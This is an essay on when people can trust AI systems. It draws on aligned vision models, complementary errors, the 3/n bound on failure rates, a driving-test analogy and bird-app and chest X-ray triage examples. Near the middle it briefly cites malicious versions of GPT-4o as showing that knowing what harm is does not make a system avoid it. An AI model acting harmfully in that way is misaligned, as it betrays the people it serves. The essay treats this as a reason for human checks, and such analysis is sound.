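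In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one model to imitate people's judgements of which images are alike, then used it to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models agreed with people better on both fine and broad distinctions, and also did better on out-of-distribution images. This is good evidence that human similarity judgements contain useful information. But the improvement was measured on particular test images, so the results support trusting the models on new images only as far as those resemble the ones tested.

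Human similarity judgements are also a limited guide to human concepts. A model that had learned only which animals people find similar might expect a shark to breathe like a dolphin, a mistake even four-year-olds usually avoid. A model could also copy people's mistakes, and Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as a common example.

A system can benefit from using concepts unlike ours. If AlphaFold2 relies on features of proteins for which biologists have no concept, there would be no reason to remove them just to make it more familiar. A system with different concepts can also give a better second opinion, because it may miss different errors. Suppose a person and a program each miss 10% of the errors in a set of documents. Together they still miss 10% if they miss the same errors, but only 1% if their misses are independent.

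In practice, people often fail to benefit from such differences. Ilievski and colleagues report that in many fields, teams of people and AI still perform worse than the better of the two alone. When the two disagree, it is harder to know which to believe if the AI reasons in an unfamiliar way. A system that reasons more like people is therefore easier for them to supervise, but less likely to catch what they miss.

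Downes (2025), who thinks people and neural networks learn in much the same way, objects that the contrast Ilievski and colleagues draw relies on older machine learning and on questionable claims about people. His criticism about machine learning is reasonable, because models can now master unfamiliar games, so the claim that statistical systems struggle beyond their training distribution is too general. He is less convincing when he dismisses the idea that people have strong prior knowledge as a scholarly way of saying "we just know", because experiments such as the number game have measured some of the preferences that people bring to new examples.

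Shared concepts seem to explain part of our trust in one another. A driving test lasts less than an hour. If a learner handles all 60 hazards she meets, her failure rate could still be as high as 5% under the 3/n bound, which would be dangerous. Examiners don't check whether she would brake for a sofa on the motorway or a child in a pumpkin costume. They assume she would, because she knows what sofas and children are.

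But the examiner has other reasons to trust the learner. Millions of people have passed similar tests, so there is a long record of how new drivers behave. The learner will be in the car herself, courts can punish her, and she can pull over if she is confused. A system could share all her concepts even if none of these reasons applied to it.

Trust based on shared concepts fails when everyone makes the same mistake. A pilot flying through cloud can feel level while the plane is turning, and a second pilot is likely to feel the same. Both learn to trust an instrument that works nothing like their sense of balance, because they know its track record and how it works. Trust based on shared concepts also fails when someone understands the concepts but intends harm, as a fraudster does. The malicious versions of GPT-4o suggest that having a concept of harm does not ensure that a system will avoid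 it.

### A bird and an X-ray

Suppose a walker has an app that names birds from photographs. At home it has been right 19 times out of 20, and now she takes it to Kenya. Most of that record no longer applies, because the app has never identified many of the birds there for her. She knows nothing about how it works, and can only guess that it will confuse birds that she would confuse too. But she can check each photograph against a field guide, and a mistake would only put a wrong entry in her notebook, so she can reasonably use the app even if it is right only half the time. She would need much better evidence of its accuracy if she were using it to identify mushrooms to eat.

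A hospital wants software to decide which chest X-rays are clear, so that those patients can go home without a doctor looking at their images. In 3,000 tests on the hospital's own X-rays, the software never missed a serious problem. But if only 1% of those images showed one, only 30 tests could have revealed a miss, so n is 30 and the software might miss up to 10% of serious problems. If the hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year and 1,000 of them show serious problems, the software could send up to 100 of those patients home. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 tests, without a miss, on images that show serious problems. Even then, a new scanner or a new disease could make the test results out of date.

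The other grounds for trust don't make up for this. Under the plan, nobody would check each answer, so a miss would be discovered only when a patient returned sicker. Inspecting the network might reveal a shortcut but couldn't show that there were none. If the software processed X-rays much as radiologists do, they could better predict what it would miss, but nobody would be checking the images it got wrong.

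The hospital could instead use the software only to set the order in which doctors read the X-rays. Doctors would still check every image, so a miss by the software would usually just delay the diagnosis, as long as they didn't hurry over the images at the bottom of the list. Their readings would also test the software on the hospital's current patients, and the hospital would need those results before it could consider sending anyone home based on the software alone.
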